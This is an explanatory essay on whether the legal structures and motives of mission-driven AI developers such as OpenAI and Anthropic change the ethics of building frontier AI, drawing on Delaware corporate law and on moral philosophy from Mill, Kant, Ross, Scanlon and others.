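# Mission-driven and non-profit AI developers: does an organisation's motive change the ethics of building frontier AI?

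## Who builds frontier AI, and under what legal forms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building the next ones. A general-purpose model is trained on very large amounts of text and other data, and people can use it for many tasks, from answering questions to writing software. Training one costs so much that only a few organisations, known as developers or labs, attempt it. Two of the best known, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), say that they build AI for the benefit of humanity, and both have adopted unusual legal structures to hold themselves to that mission. People disagree about whether this makes any moral difference, and much of the disagreement is about who can overrule whom when financial interests conflict with the public good.

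Someone might misuse a frontier AI model to make a weapon or spread propaganda on a huge scale. Developers might lose control of AI systems that act on their own. A person or group with sole control of the strongest systems could gain enormous power over everyone else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has voiced this last worry, arguing that AI should be broadly distributed and that no handful of companies or governments should control it (Business Today, *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power*, 2026). In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (2024), the law professors McDonnell and Rozenshtein class such dangers as externalities, costs that fall on people outside the bargain between a company and its customers. They doubt that ordinary regulation can cope, because regulators know less than the companies do and research can move abroad.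 If they are right, a lot depends on how the developers are run.

### Four legal forms

In an ordinary company, the stockholders elect the directors. At a young company, venture-capital firms hold many of the votes. These firms also insist on board seats when they invest, which gives them a say over senior appointments, budgets and whether to sell the business (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*). The directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders. In Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, they must try "to maximize the value of the corporation over the long-term", and may look after anyone else only as a means to that end, according to a recent judgment quoted in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026). Stockholders can sue directors who breach these duties. Any surplus also belongs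 to the stockholders, whether the company pays it out or reinvests it.

The phrase "over the long-term" gives directors more discretion than it may seem to. A board that holds back a risky model because an accident could ruin the company is serving its stockholders, and courts seldom second-guess an informed decision by directors with no personal stake in it. Directors have less discretion when control of the company is up for sale. Under the Revlon rule, named after a 1986 case, they must then seek the best price reasonably available. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter. Even if its directors had thought Elon Musk the wrong person to police a public forum, refusing his offer would have breached their duties because it was so far above their advisers' estimate of the company's worth.

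A charity is a kind of non-profit that must spend what it has on a public purpose. Like other non-profits, it may earn a surplus but may not pay it out to owners or managers. It has no owners, so there are no stockholders to vote its directors out, and the sitting directors usually choose their own successors. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI states that the directors of OpenAI's charity owe their duties to the organisation, its mission and the public beneficiaries. Those beneficiaries do not normally sue, and a state's attorney general acts for them. In OpenAI's case, the beneficiaries are "all of humanity", as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) notes.

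A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit it will promote. Delaware created the form in 2013. As in an ordinary corporation, stockholders elect the directors, own the surplus and are the only people who can sue over the directors' duties. The duties themselves are different, as the next few paragraphs explain. Few PBCs are publicly traded, and until 2026 the notable ones were companies such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, both far smaller than the AI developers.

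A charity or trust can also control a company. This arrangement is a way of dividing up the shares rather than a separate legal form. The charity or trust holds a special class of stock with the right to appoint some or all of the directors, while investors hold stock that gives them a claim on the profits and much less say over the board. The directors' duties, and the stockholders' right to sue over them, depend on the type of company, which can be a PBC. All stockholders, including the charity, share any surplus in proportion to their holdings. An attorney general can hold the charity's board accountable and, through it, put some pressure on the company. Oversight of a private trust depends largely on whom its terms allow to enforce them. McDonnell and Rozenshtein point out that the arrangement has a track record, chiefly in Denmark, where charitable foundations own many businesses.

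### Why the PBC duty is hard to enforce

Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. The statute doesn't specify how much weight each should get, so a board could give the public benefit nearly all the weight or almost none and still describe the result as a balance.

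Other sections of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter make a challenge difficult. Directors owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries as such, so the beneficiaries have no claim. Stockholders may sue to enforce the balance only if they own, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. OpenAI was still private in June 2026, when it was valued at $852 billion (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*), so its stockholders needed about $17 billion of stock to sue. Anthropic went public in November 2026, so its stockholders need only $2 million of stock, roughly a millionth of the company.

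A stockholder who meets that requirement must still overcome a safe harbour for directors. The court must treat directors as having done their duty if their decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not by itself count as a conflict of interest. If there is no conflict, even a proven failure to balance interests is neither bad faith nor disloyalty unless the charter provides otherwise. This matters because charters commonly free directors from paying damages for lesser breaches. The stockholder may also have little evidence, because the company must report on its public benefit only every two years, only to stockholders, and against objectives and standards that its own board has chosen.

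The first written ruling on these directors' duties came in July 2026. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, was running out of cash. Two existing lenders offered a rescue that could raise their stake from about 25% to about 85%. The deal priced shares at $2.25, down from $15.50 in the last funding round. Other stockholders sued, mainly arguing that the committee that approved the deal had not searched hard enough for a better one. The court dismissed the case. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs needed to allege that the directors had failed to inform themselves about all three interests, but they had complained only about money.

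This result weakens the hope that lawsuits will hold a PBC to its public purpose. Only stockholders can bring the claim, and they usually care about money, but a complaint about money alone is not enough. MPower's directors never had to show that they had considered the students. Still, one trial-court decision about a student lender does not settle the law, and the judge left open whether courts might examine the sale of a PBC more closely in a future case. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, read the ruling as giving boards significant protection and flexibility.

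That flexibility protects directors who want to serve the mission from stockholders who would rather have the money. The court held that the Revlon rule does not bind PBC directors, so a board in the position of Twitter's could turn down the highest bidder for the public's sake. As a restraint on directors who want profit, PBC status still looks much like the "fig leaf" that McDonnell and Rozenshtein called it in 2024. The status is also fairly easy to drop, because in 2020 Delaware removed the supermajority vote that stockholders once needed to convert a PBC back into an ordinary company.

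### The main developers in December 2026

None of the main developers is simply a non-profit any longer, though many people still think of OpenAI, and sometimes Anthropic, as one. McDonnell and Rozenshtein, for example, wrote of "the nonprofit AI labs" in 2024. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* reinforces this impression by stating that "OpenAI remains a nonprofit", which is true of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity at the top. The Foundation sits above OpenAI Group PBC, a for-profit public benefit corporation (PBC) that runs the business. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the Foundation's stake in the company at 26% in October 2025, slightly less than Microsoft's stake of about 27%. Anthropic is also a for-profit PBC.

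Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake, picks four of the company's seven directors, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on certain matters, including the election of the other directors. Founder control is not unique to mission-driven companies. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) compares Anthropic's five classes of stock with those two founders' arrangements.

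Among the conventional rivals, Google DeepMind is part of a public for-profit company and Meta is itself one, according to a July 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The comparison also says that xAI, Musk's AI company, had registered in Nevada as a benefit corporation. Nevada's attorney general can sue a benefit corporation for straying from its purpose. Delaware gives its attorney general no such power over PBCs. xAI has since become a division of SpaceX, which is an ordinary Texas corporation according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so the Nevada safeguard no longer covers the business.

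In November 2026, company records showed 31 outside partners investing in DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer. They included arms of the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL, both of which had invested in an earlier round. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* that the investors bought into a partnership whose managing partner is a firm that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, owns almost entirely. IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) puts Liang's direct and indirect stake at about 67%.

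| Developer | Legal form | Who chooses the directors | Who has a claim on the surplus | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC under the control of a charity | The OpenAI Foundation, all of them | The Foundation, Microsoft, employees and other investors | OpenAI |
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust that elects most of the board | The trust, four of seven; stockholders, chiefly the co-founders, the rest | Stockholders | Bilanz; KSL |
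| Google DeepMind | Part of an ordinary listed company | Stockholders of Alphabet, Google's parent | Alphabet's stockholders | Future of Life Institute |
| Meta | Ordinary listed company | Stockholders, with Zuckerberg holding most of the votes | Stockholders | Future of Life Institute |
| SpaceX's AI division | Part of an ordinary Texas corporation | SpaceX's stockholders | SpaceX's stockholders | SpaceX |
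| DeepSeek | Chinese for-profit company | Shareholders, with Liang in control | Liang and outside investors | 刘; IT之家 |

Legal form is a poor guide to what the people in charge want. 刘 describes the DeepSeek of a year earlier as a team driven by technological idealism, yet it had no special charter. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 share prospectus, but the motto was not binding. People can have a motive that no legal structure protects, and they can lose that motive while the structure they set up remains.

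### The argument and two denials

The case for treating mission-driven developers differently needs both the motive and the structure. It runs roughly as follows.

1. Building frontier AI means making decisions under uncertainty, and where rules and tests do not settle a decision, the motives of the people making it will shape it.
2. Legal structure can protect a motive, by fixing who appoints the directors and what those directors may put first.
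3. So a developer with a mission, and a structure that protects it, may be justified in building frontier AI where a developer that seeks profit is not.

OpenAI's arrangements illustrate the first step. A safety committee of its charity can halt a model's release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release", in the Delaware Department of Justice's words. Thresholds can't settle when the committee should do that, so its members have to use their judgement, and it matters what they care about. The conclusion is qualified with "may", so someone could accept all three steps and still think that no existing developer qualifies.

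One objection to the argument is that the motive does not survive financial pressure. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the charity's control of OpenAI "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That is a little too strong, since the non-profit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but his return within a week supports Weissman's view. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly". Kreps wondered whether competition, including from Chinese models with fewer restrictions, would lead Anthropic and OpenAI to loosen the restrictions on their own models.

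The other argument is that even a sincere and well-protected motive can do harm. People who are sure they are working for humanity may take risks on its behalf that they would condemn in a competitor, and may discount anyone who objects. Kreps spoke of Silicon Valley "echo chambers" whose members "really think that what they're doing is for the good of humanity". Stronger legal protection does not solve this problem. McDonnell and Rozenshtein warn that a board protected from investors is also hard to hold to account if it misunderstands its own mission.

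## Whether a motive can make an act right or wrong

Suppose two developers finish identical models on the same day. Both run the same safety tests and find that the models will probably do a great deal of good, with a small chance that someone will use them to hurt a lot of people. Both release their models at the same price and with the same safeguards, but one does it for the money and the other to benefit humanity. Each developer has a single owner who makes every decision, so we can set aside the question of whether an organisation can have a motive. Do the two releases differ morally?

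A motive is the reason that moves someone to act. In *Motive and Rightness* (2011), the philosopher Steven Sverdlik defines it more exactly as the agent's ultimate desire that explains an action or some feature of it, according to Pendergraft's review of the same title. If a person drinks coffee to be alert for the afternoon, the motive is the desire to be alert, and the desire for coffee follows from it.

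*Intention, Character, and Double Effect* distinguishes intended effects, which an agent seeks as an end or as a means, from foreseen effects, which the agent expects and causes but does not seek. Character consists of lasting dispositions. A strong and stable desire for money may amount to a character trait, as Adams notes in *Motive Utilitarianism* (1976), but many motives come and go.

Both owners intend people to use and pay for the model, and both foresee some misuse without intending it. Their motives differ, but a single release is weak evidence of either owner's character.

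### Right acts and worthy agents

As a utilitarian, John Stuart Mill believed that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he argued that someone who saves a drowning person does what is right, whether they act from duty or in the hope of a reward. In his view, the motive affects what we should think of the rescuer, but not whether the rescue was right.

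Mill did not spell out why. Sverdlik, in *Consequentialism, Moral Motivation and the Deontic Relevance of Motives*, offers a reconstruction, with some hesitation about whether Mill would have put it this way ("deontic" refers to whether an act is required, permitted or wrong):

1. Whether an act is right depends only on its consequences.
2. The motive of an act is one of its causes, so it is not among the consequences.
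3. So the motive cannot affect whether the act is right.

If this is correct, the two releases are either both right or both wrong. The profit-seeking owner's desire for money does not make the release wrong. John Austin, an earlier utilitarian, observed that a man who digs or spins to put money in his purse still adds to the stock of goods that everyone enjoys. The other owner's benevolence does not make the release right, either. Mill thought it wrong to betray a friend's trust, even to help another friend to whom one owes more.

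The clergyman J. Llewellyn Davies asked Mill about a tyrant whose enemy jumps into the sea to escape. If the tyrant saves him from drowning in order to torture him, has the tyrant done the right thing? Mill replied that Davies had confused motive with intention. The tyrant's rescue is only the first step of a longer and much worse act, so he differs from an ordinary rescuer in what he does as well as why he does it.

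The reply works, but it treats much of what people ordinarily call motive as part of the act. If the profit-seeking owner already plans to remove the safeguards once customers depend on the model, Mill would have to call that release a different act from the benevolent owner's, even though an observer at the time couldn't tell them apart. His claim that motive is irrelevant applies only to owners who have the same plans.

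Immanuel Kant did not think that consequences determine what is right, but his best-known example also suggests that an act can be right even if the motive is self-interest. *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) describes a merchant who charges everyone the same price, even a child, because a reputation for fair dealing is good for trade. His customers are "honestly served", and he has acted as duty requires. But for Kant, an act has moral worth only if the agent does it because it is right, so the merchant deserves no moral credit for his honesty.

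The profit-seeking owner looks a lot like this merchant. The benevolent owner is more like another of Kant's examples, a friend of humanity who helps people because he enjoys seeing them happy. Kant says that such a man deserves praise and encouragement but not esteem, and treats his sympathy as the same kind of motive as a love of honour. The man's actions would have moral worth only if he lost his sympathy and went on helping because he ought to. For Kant, then, an owner who releases a model out of warm feeling for humanity acts with no more moral worth than the merchant does.

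Many philosophers find this too severe. Bernard Williams imagined a man who can save either his wife or a stranger, and who saves his wife after reflecting that morality permits it. Williams said the man has had "one thought too many", a phrase Sverdlik quotes.

Kant may also be unable to separate an act's rightness from its motive. His test for an act is whether everyone could follow the agent's maxim, the principle the agent acts on, and a maxim often includes the agent's purpose. It seems that everyone could follow "Release well-tested products in order to earn a living" but not "Release whatever pays". A developer could make the same release on either maxim, so the test seems to permit the act in one case and forbid it in the other, whereas the merchant example suggests that the act conforms to duty in both.

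The British philosopher W. D. Ross reached Mill's conclusion without relying on utilitarianism. In *The General Nature of What Is Right*, he starts from the idea that a duty must be something a person can do here and now. People cannot produce a desire by deciding to have it, so they can have a duty to act in a certain way but not to have a certain motive. For example, the profit-seeking owner can choose to hold back a model today but cannot choose to start loving humanity.

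Ross adds that a duty to act from a sense of duty leads to a regress. If my duty is to keep a promise from the sense that keeping it is my duty, then I must be thinking that my duty is just to keep the promise. That thought misdescribes my duty because it leaves out the motive. If I add the motive to the thought, the same problem arises at the next level.

Ross rejects the obvious objection that a man who paid his debts all his life out of pure selfishness would then have done everything morality requires. He argues that the man would have neglected a separate duty to cultivate better motives over time. The man would also have done his other duties only "by accident", which Ross thinks makes a very great difference to the moral goodness of those acts.

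A harder objection is that people often have several motives at once and can choose which to act on. Pendergraft explains that Sverdlik's book emphasises such cases. An owner who wants both money and the public good would then be choosing a motive as well as an act. Ross answers that the duty is to do whatever the better motive supports. Since both motives support release in this case, the owner's duty is the same whichever one they act on.

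### Intended harm and foreseen harm

The doctrine of double effect makes more room for what goes on in the agent's mind. Thomas Aquinas usually gets the credit for it, because he argued that people may kill in self-defence if they are trying to save their own lives and not trying to kill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the traditional conditions under which someone may cause a serious harm in the course of doing good:

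- The act itself must be good or at least neutral.
- The agent must intend the good effect and not the bad one.
- The bad effect must not be the means to the good one.
- The good effect must be important enough to justify the bad one.

Many defenders add that the agent must try to minimise the harm. The standard illustration is a pair of bomber pilots who will kill the same number of civilians. One aims at the civilians to break the enemy's morale. The other aims at a military target and knows that civilians nearby will die. According to the doctrine, only the second pilot may go ahead, and only if the target is important enough to justify the deaths.

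The doctrine makes intention matter, but it does not distinguish between the two owners, because neither intends the misuse or needs it for anything. The evidence and the safeguards, which are the same for both, determine whether the benefits are large enough and whether the owner has done enough to limit the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against the common misreading that harm is acceptable whenever it is a side effect. An owner cannot excuse a reckless release by pointing out that nobody wanted the accident.

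In some versions of the case, the benevolent owner fares worse under the doctrine than the profit-seeking one. Suppose the benevolent owner believes governments will regulate AI only after a frightening accident, and releases the model hoping it will cause a small one. The purpose is good, but the harm is the means of achieving it, which the doctrine forbids. An owner who releases the same model for money, and would much rather nobody got hurt, does not break that condition.

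Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, defends a broader version of the doctrine. On his version, a harm is harder to justify whenever the agent deliberately involves the victims in something to serve a purpose, even if the harm itself is of no use to the agent. He argues that such an agent presumes that the victim "is available for one's purposes". If an owner releases a model partly to find out what goes wrong, so that the next model will be safer, the people it harms have been serving as test subjects. Harming them would need a stronger justification than harming people as an ordinary side effect, whoever the owner is.

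One critic of the whole doctrine, the Harvard philosopher T. M. Scanlon, objects in *Intention and Permissibility* that nobody has satisfactorily explained why the difference between intending and foreseeing harm should matter. He also uses an example from Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which a runaway trolley is heading for five people and a bystander can turn it onto a side track where it will hit one person. The side track loops back towards the five, so the trolley would reach them if the one person's body did not stop it. Turning the trolley still seems permissible, even though hitting the one is part of how the five survive.

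Thomson and Scanlon share a more general argument, which the philosopher Holton describes as initially compelling. They argue that a doctor deciding whether to give a dying patient a fatal dose of a painkiller should consider the act and its effects, not the doctor's own intentions. Frugé (2019), in *Possible intentions and the doctrine of double effect*, notes that many people find it absurd for the permissibility of an act to depend on the agent's actual intention. If it did, one doctor could be permitted to give the injection while another at the same bedside was not, because their intentions differed.

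Scanlon (2008), in *Moral Dimensions*, turns this into a theory. As Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, presents it, the argument runs:

1. Whether an act is permissible depends on whether some principle that nobody could reasonably reject would allow it.
2. An agent's reasons show whether the agent weighed the right considerations in deciding what to do.
3. So bad reasons are normally grounds for criticising the way someone decided, and do not make the act itself impermissible.

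On this view, a profit-seeking owner who never considered the victims has decided badly, but the release may still be permissible if the evidence was good enough to justify it. In that case, the benevolent owner's release is permissible for the same reasons.

Scanlon does think the two releases differ in what he calls meaning, the significance for other people of the agent's willingness to act for those reasons. Gibbard's *Shoulds and Shouldn’ts* gives the example of a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture purely for publicity. The tyrant does what morality demands, but the man has no reason to be grateful.

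Scanlon thinks motives can also affect permissibility indirectly. In one of his examples, a person hoping for an inheritance pretends to care about a rich relative's health, and the relative is generous only because the affection seems real. A profit-seeking owner who poses as a benefactor of humanity, and so attracts donations or talented staff who accept less pay, does the same kind of wrong. The wrong is the deception, so an owner who was open about seeking profit would not commit it.

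Lillehammer thinks Scanlon concedes too little. Suppose I tell your friends, in front of you, that you entered a talent contest and the judges turned away in disgust. The story is true, and they would have found out anyway, but I tell it purely to humiliate you. We naturally think this is wrong because of why I did it, and Lillehammer sees no need for a deeper explanation. He makes a similar point about a pilot who bombs civilians for no military purpose, simply to exterminate them.

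These are good counterexamples to the claim that intention never makes an act wrong in its own right. They give us less reason to judge the two owners differently, because in each of them the agent wants somebody to suffer. A greedy owner doesn't want anyone hurt and would be happy to make the same money safely.

Lillehammer also attacks one of Scanlon's supporting premises, which is close to the one Ross used. Scanlon holds that permissibility applies only to things we can choose between, and that we cannot choose what to see as a reason. Lillehammer replies that people settle on both means and ends by judging what they have reason to do. If that rules out choosing ends, it also rules out choosing means, and then nothing anyone did as a means could be impermissible. If Lillehammer is right, greed could in principle make a release wrong, though someone would still have to explain how.

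### When a motive could tip the balance

Sverdlik gives the most developed explanation. He accepts the consequentialist idea that outcomes decide what is right, but thinks Mill's argument about motives fails in rare cases, because a motive continues to guide an act after it begins and other people react to the motive.

His example is two teenagers deciding whether to visit their grandmother. One enjoys playing cards with her, so a visit would give teenager and grandmother 10 units of happiness each, a total of 20. The other would visit only out of duty and could not hide it, so teenager and grandmother would each lose 5, a total of −10. If either teenager stays away, that teenager gains 10 elsewhere and the grandmother loses 5, a total of 5. The first teenager therefore ought to visit and the second ought not to, even though the act is of the same kind, because their motives differ.

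Little of this applies to releasing software to millions of strangers. Sverdlik himself expects motives to matter mainly in what Williams called "human gestures", such as a visit or a kiss. The two models and their safeguards are identical, so the motive could make a difference only through people's reactions. If people learned that someone had risked their safety for money, they might feel insulted. A consequentialist should count that, but it would change the verdict only when the decision was already very close. A benevolent motive could also have a bad effect, since people who trust the benevolent owner might use the model less carefully.

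On Sverdlik's theory, a motive cannot matter at all if nobody ever discovers it and it has no effect on how the agent acts. Pendergraft finds this odd. One of the book's main examples is a person who refuses to shake someone's hand out of racism, and the theory implies that perfectly hidden racism would not make the refusal wrong.

Sverdlik suggests that a desire for money might make otherwise permissible sex wrong. Pendergraft also objects that this desire, unlike racism or malice, seems morally neutral, and it is hard to see how a neutral motive and a neutral act could combine to make a wrong act. Critics who say that the profit motive by itself makes an otherwise acceptable release wrong face the same objection.

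One theory would give the benevolent owner a real advantage. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore believed that some attitudes are good in themselves, apart from their effects. Moore later denied that this could change which acts are right, but Sverdlik shows with some simple numbers that it could. To apply those numbers to the two owners, suppose that releasing the model would produce 10 units of good and holding it back would produce 12. The profit-seeking owner should hold it back. But if the benevolent owner would release it out of a love of humanity that is itself worth 3 units, releasing it would produce 13 units in total, and this owner should do so.

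This is nearly the conclusion a defender of mission-driven developers wants, with the same release wrong for one developer and right for another. It has two serious weaknesses. First, the calculation assumes the benevolent owner would have no valuable motive for holding the model back. But an owner who loves humanity could surely hold it back for that reason too, which would raise the total for holding back to 15 and restore the original verdict.

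The other weakness is that other people end up 2 units worse off, and the quality of the owner's feelings is supposed to make up for their loss. The value of one person's good motive presumably does not grow as the number of people at risk rises from ten to ten million. Sverdlik finds this kind of theory less plausible than his own. According to Pendergraft, he reasons that a desire is an attitude whose function is to change the world, so the value seems to lie in the change and not in the desire.

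### Judging the motive by its effects

Robert Adams asks instead how to tell whether a motive is a good one. He examines one possible answer, which he calls motive utilitarianism. It holds that one pattern of motivation is better than another to the extent that it is more useful. Adams shows that judging motives this way can conflict with judging acts.

Jack, an art lover, is visiting the cathedral at Chartres. He is so keen to see everything that he stays all day, even spending time on a choir screen he doesn't enjoy much. As a result he misses dinner and has to drive for hours in the dark, which he hates. By utilitarian standards he ought to have skipped the choir screen. But he would have enjoyed the whole cathedral less if he had kept checking whether each extra minute was worth it. His enthusiasm made the day a success, even though it also led him to do something wrong by those standards.

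A good motive does not guarantee a right act. The benevolent owner may have the best motive anyone could have in that position and still be wrong to release. One release also cannot show which owner's motive is better, because that depends on everything each motive leads to.

Adams admits that an industrialist's greed may sometimes do more good than a kinder motive would, even predictably, and that we still want to call greed the worse motive. One response is to judge a motive by its average usefulness across all the people and occasions where it might arise. But that average depends on how we describe the motive. "To benefit humanity" probably has a good record, while "to benefit humanity by building a dangerous technology before anyone else does" might have a very different one, and both could accurately describe the same owner's motive. Adams doubts that any purely utilitarian theory of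 good motives is correct, though he thinks usefulness has to count for something.

### Four roles for a motive

A motive might make an act right or wrong. It can also indicate what the agent will do later, give outsiders evidence about whether to trust the agent, and express an attitude to the people at risk. These roles are easy to confuse, but objections based on them need different replies. Someone who objects that a company is building frontier AI "just for the money" might mean that this makes the work wrong, that the company will cut corners later, that the public shouldn't believe its assurances, or that it is insulting to be put in danger for somebody else's profit.

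The insult is real, and Scanlon's idea of meaning explains it. Lillehammer explains that, for Scanlon, to blame someone is to judge that their reasons reveal an attitude that damages their relations with others, and to change one's own attitude in response. Suppose somebody uses one of the models to cause a disaster. The victims' families could reasonably feel differently about an owner who took the risk for money than about one who took it in the hope of curing diseases, even if both releases were permissible.

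But benevolence doesn't obviously send a better message than profit-seeking. The profit-seeking owner treated the victims' safety as less important than income, while the benevolent owner treated it as something to trade for other people's benefit without asking the victims. Some people would resent that just as much.

Outsiders cannot see a motive, so they have to infer it from conduct, and much conduct fits more than one motive. Kant's merchant charges fair prices because there is a lot of trade and cheating would lose him customers, but an honest merchant in the same street would charge the same. Similarly, the two releases are identical, so outsiders cannot tell from them which owner is which. They can tell only from a decision in which the public good conflicts with making money. Kreps made this point when she said that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly.

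An owner's statements about their own motives are even weaker evidence, because a profit-seeking owner also gains from a reputation for benevolence. An outsider who trusts the owner because of a mission statement may stop looking for better evidence, such as the test results.

### Decisions after the release

So far, the running case has ended on the day of the release, which is unrealistic. Suppose that three months later, each owner's staff discover that the model gives real help with making a dangerous virus when requests are phrased a certain way. Nobody outside the organisation knows, and no law or company policy covers the situation. The owner can withdraw the model until there is a fix, or keep selling it and hope nobody exploits the flaw.

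Some invented figures show how motive can lead two owners whose earlier acts were indistinguishable to make opposite choices. If the model were withdrawn, its owner would lose $100 million in profit and its users would lose benefits worth $200 million. Leaving it on sale would do an expected $500 million of harm to other people, of which the owner expects to pay only $50 million in damages. The profit-seeking owner leaves the model on sale because the damages would be less than the lost profit. The benevolent owner withdraws it because the $500 million of harm is greater than the $300 million that the owner and users would lose together.

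The benevolent owner is not always the more cautious one. Suppose instead that users would lose $600 million if the model were withdrawn, and that the expected damages from leaving it on sale are $150 million. The profit-seeking owner now withdraws the model, because $150 million is more than the $100 million it would lose by doing so. The benevolent owner leaves it on sale, because withdrawal would cost the owner and users $700 million in total. By utilitarian standards that is the right decision if the estimates are right, but the owner made the estimates, and the people who would suffer from a mistake had no say in them. An outsider who knows an owner's motive can tell which costs the owner will take into account, but not how safe the owner will be.

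Even someone who thinks that motives never make acts right or wrong should accept that this matters to the original release. The argument is short:

1. Whether it is acceptable to release a model depends on how much harm is likely to follow.
2. How much harm follows depends partly on decisions that the owner will make later, in situations that nobody has foreseen.
3. The owner's motive is evidence of how those decisions will go.
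4. So the owner's motive is relevant to whether the release is acceptable.

In these steps, the motive matters morally only because it affects what the owner does, just as a surgeon's eyesight matters because it affects the operation. If a law or a binding contract settled in advance what the owner must do about every dangerous flaw, and someone reliably enforced it, the argument would no longer depend on the motive.

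The philosophers who separate motive from rightness all allow that motives can indicate how someone is likely to act. Mill says that a motive matters especially when it reveals "a bent of character" from which useful or harmful actions are likely to come. Kant writes that right conduct is "only contingent and precarious" when it does not come from respect for the moral law, because other motives will sometimes produce right actions but more often wrong ones. According to Lillehammer, Scanlon accepts that an agent's intentions can affect whether an act is permissible when they have "predictive significance", such as when someone who breaks a promise out of spite is likely to do further harm.

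One might object that this confuses two acts. The owner decides in January to release the model and decides in April whether to withdraw it. If the April decision is wrong, that is no reason to condemn the January one. Adams says something similar about Jack. Even if Jack had once trained himself to be more carefree, staying at the choir screen would be a new choice, which he could still make differently, and we can judge it separately.

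That is a fair point about blame, but it is less convincing as advice about whether the release should go ahead. A regulator or investor deciding in January whether to support the release cannot make the owner's April decision and can only estimate what it will be. An honest owner is in a similar position. Someone who knows they will not withdraw a profitable product shouldn't justify releasing it by pointing out that they could.

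How well a motive predicts what someone will do varies a great deal. Sverdlik recounts Bentham's observation that a motive leads to action only together with beliefs, so two people who both want to do God's will may do very different things if they disagree about what it is. The same is true of two people who both want to benefit humanity but disagree about how dangerous AI is. A motive is also a poor guide to a decision that the person who has it may not be there to make. The benevolent owner could sell the company in February, and what happened in April would then depend on the buyer's motives.

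## What an organisation's motive is, and what non-profit status changes

The two owners who released identical models each made every decision alone. A real developer has directors, executives, investors and often thousands of employees, who want different things and come and go. When people say that OpenAI wants to benefit humanity, or that Meta wants profit, it isn't obvious whose wants they mean.

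### Whether a group can have a motive

The philosopher Peter French argued that a corporation can act intentionally because it has an "internal decision structure". This consists of an organisational chart, which fixes who decides what, and a set of rules for telling when a decision by those people counts as the corporation's. If a developer's board votes to release a new model in March after reading the test results that company policy requires, the vote counts as the company's decision, whereas a remark by the chief executive over dinner that the model should come out in March does not. The company's reason for the release is that the model passed the tests, even if no director voted for that reason. One director may have voted yes to please the chief executive, and another because they wanted to go home.

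French's critics object that if a corporation's charter and organisational chart define what counts as a corporate act, the corporation can never break the law, since no charter authorises a crime. They also say that charts seldom show how people really make decisions, and they suspect French of changing the meaning of "intend". People say that a chess computer intends to take a bishop, but hardly anyone concludes from this that it has motives.

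Christian List and Philip Pettit, in their book *Group Agency* (2011), start instead from a puzzle about voting. Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* illustrates it with three judges who must decide whether to grant someone a retrial. The law requires one if the first trial used inadmissible evidence, or if somebody forced the defendant to confess. The judges see the case like this:

| | Inadmissible evidence? | Forced confession? | Retrial? |
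|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

Two of the three judges favour a retrial, but a majority rejects each of the grounds for one. If the court votes on the grounds and then applies the law, it refuses the retrial even though most of its members favour one. If it votes directly on the outcome, it orders a retrial but cannot give a reason that most of its members accept.

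A developer's safety committee could end up in the same position. Suppose its rule is to delay any model that either helps people make weapons or evades monitoring. One member thinks the model helps with weapons, another thinks it evades monitoring, and the third thinks it does neither. If they vote on each danger separately, each gets only one vote, and the committee releases a model that two of its three members would have delayed.

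According to List and Pettit, a group that wants to give consistent reasons for its actions must sometimes adopt positions that follow from its earlier ones, even if its members disagree. They conclude that we should treat such a group as an agent with its own attitudes.

Other philosophers think that only the members have attitudes. The court's verdict still comes from three people's votes and a rule that people chose, so there is no need for an extra mind. Treating the court as an agent can even hide what happened. Suppose Judge A wants a retrial and can get one by pretending to believe that the confession was forced, which would give that ground a majority too. We would then need to know Judge A's motive to understand the verdict, and it would be misleading to say that the court believed the defendant.

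*Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* argues that efforts to make companies more responsible have achieved little because they mistakenly treat companies as moral agents, and that people should pursue the same goals through politics.

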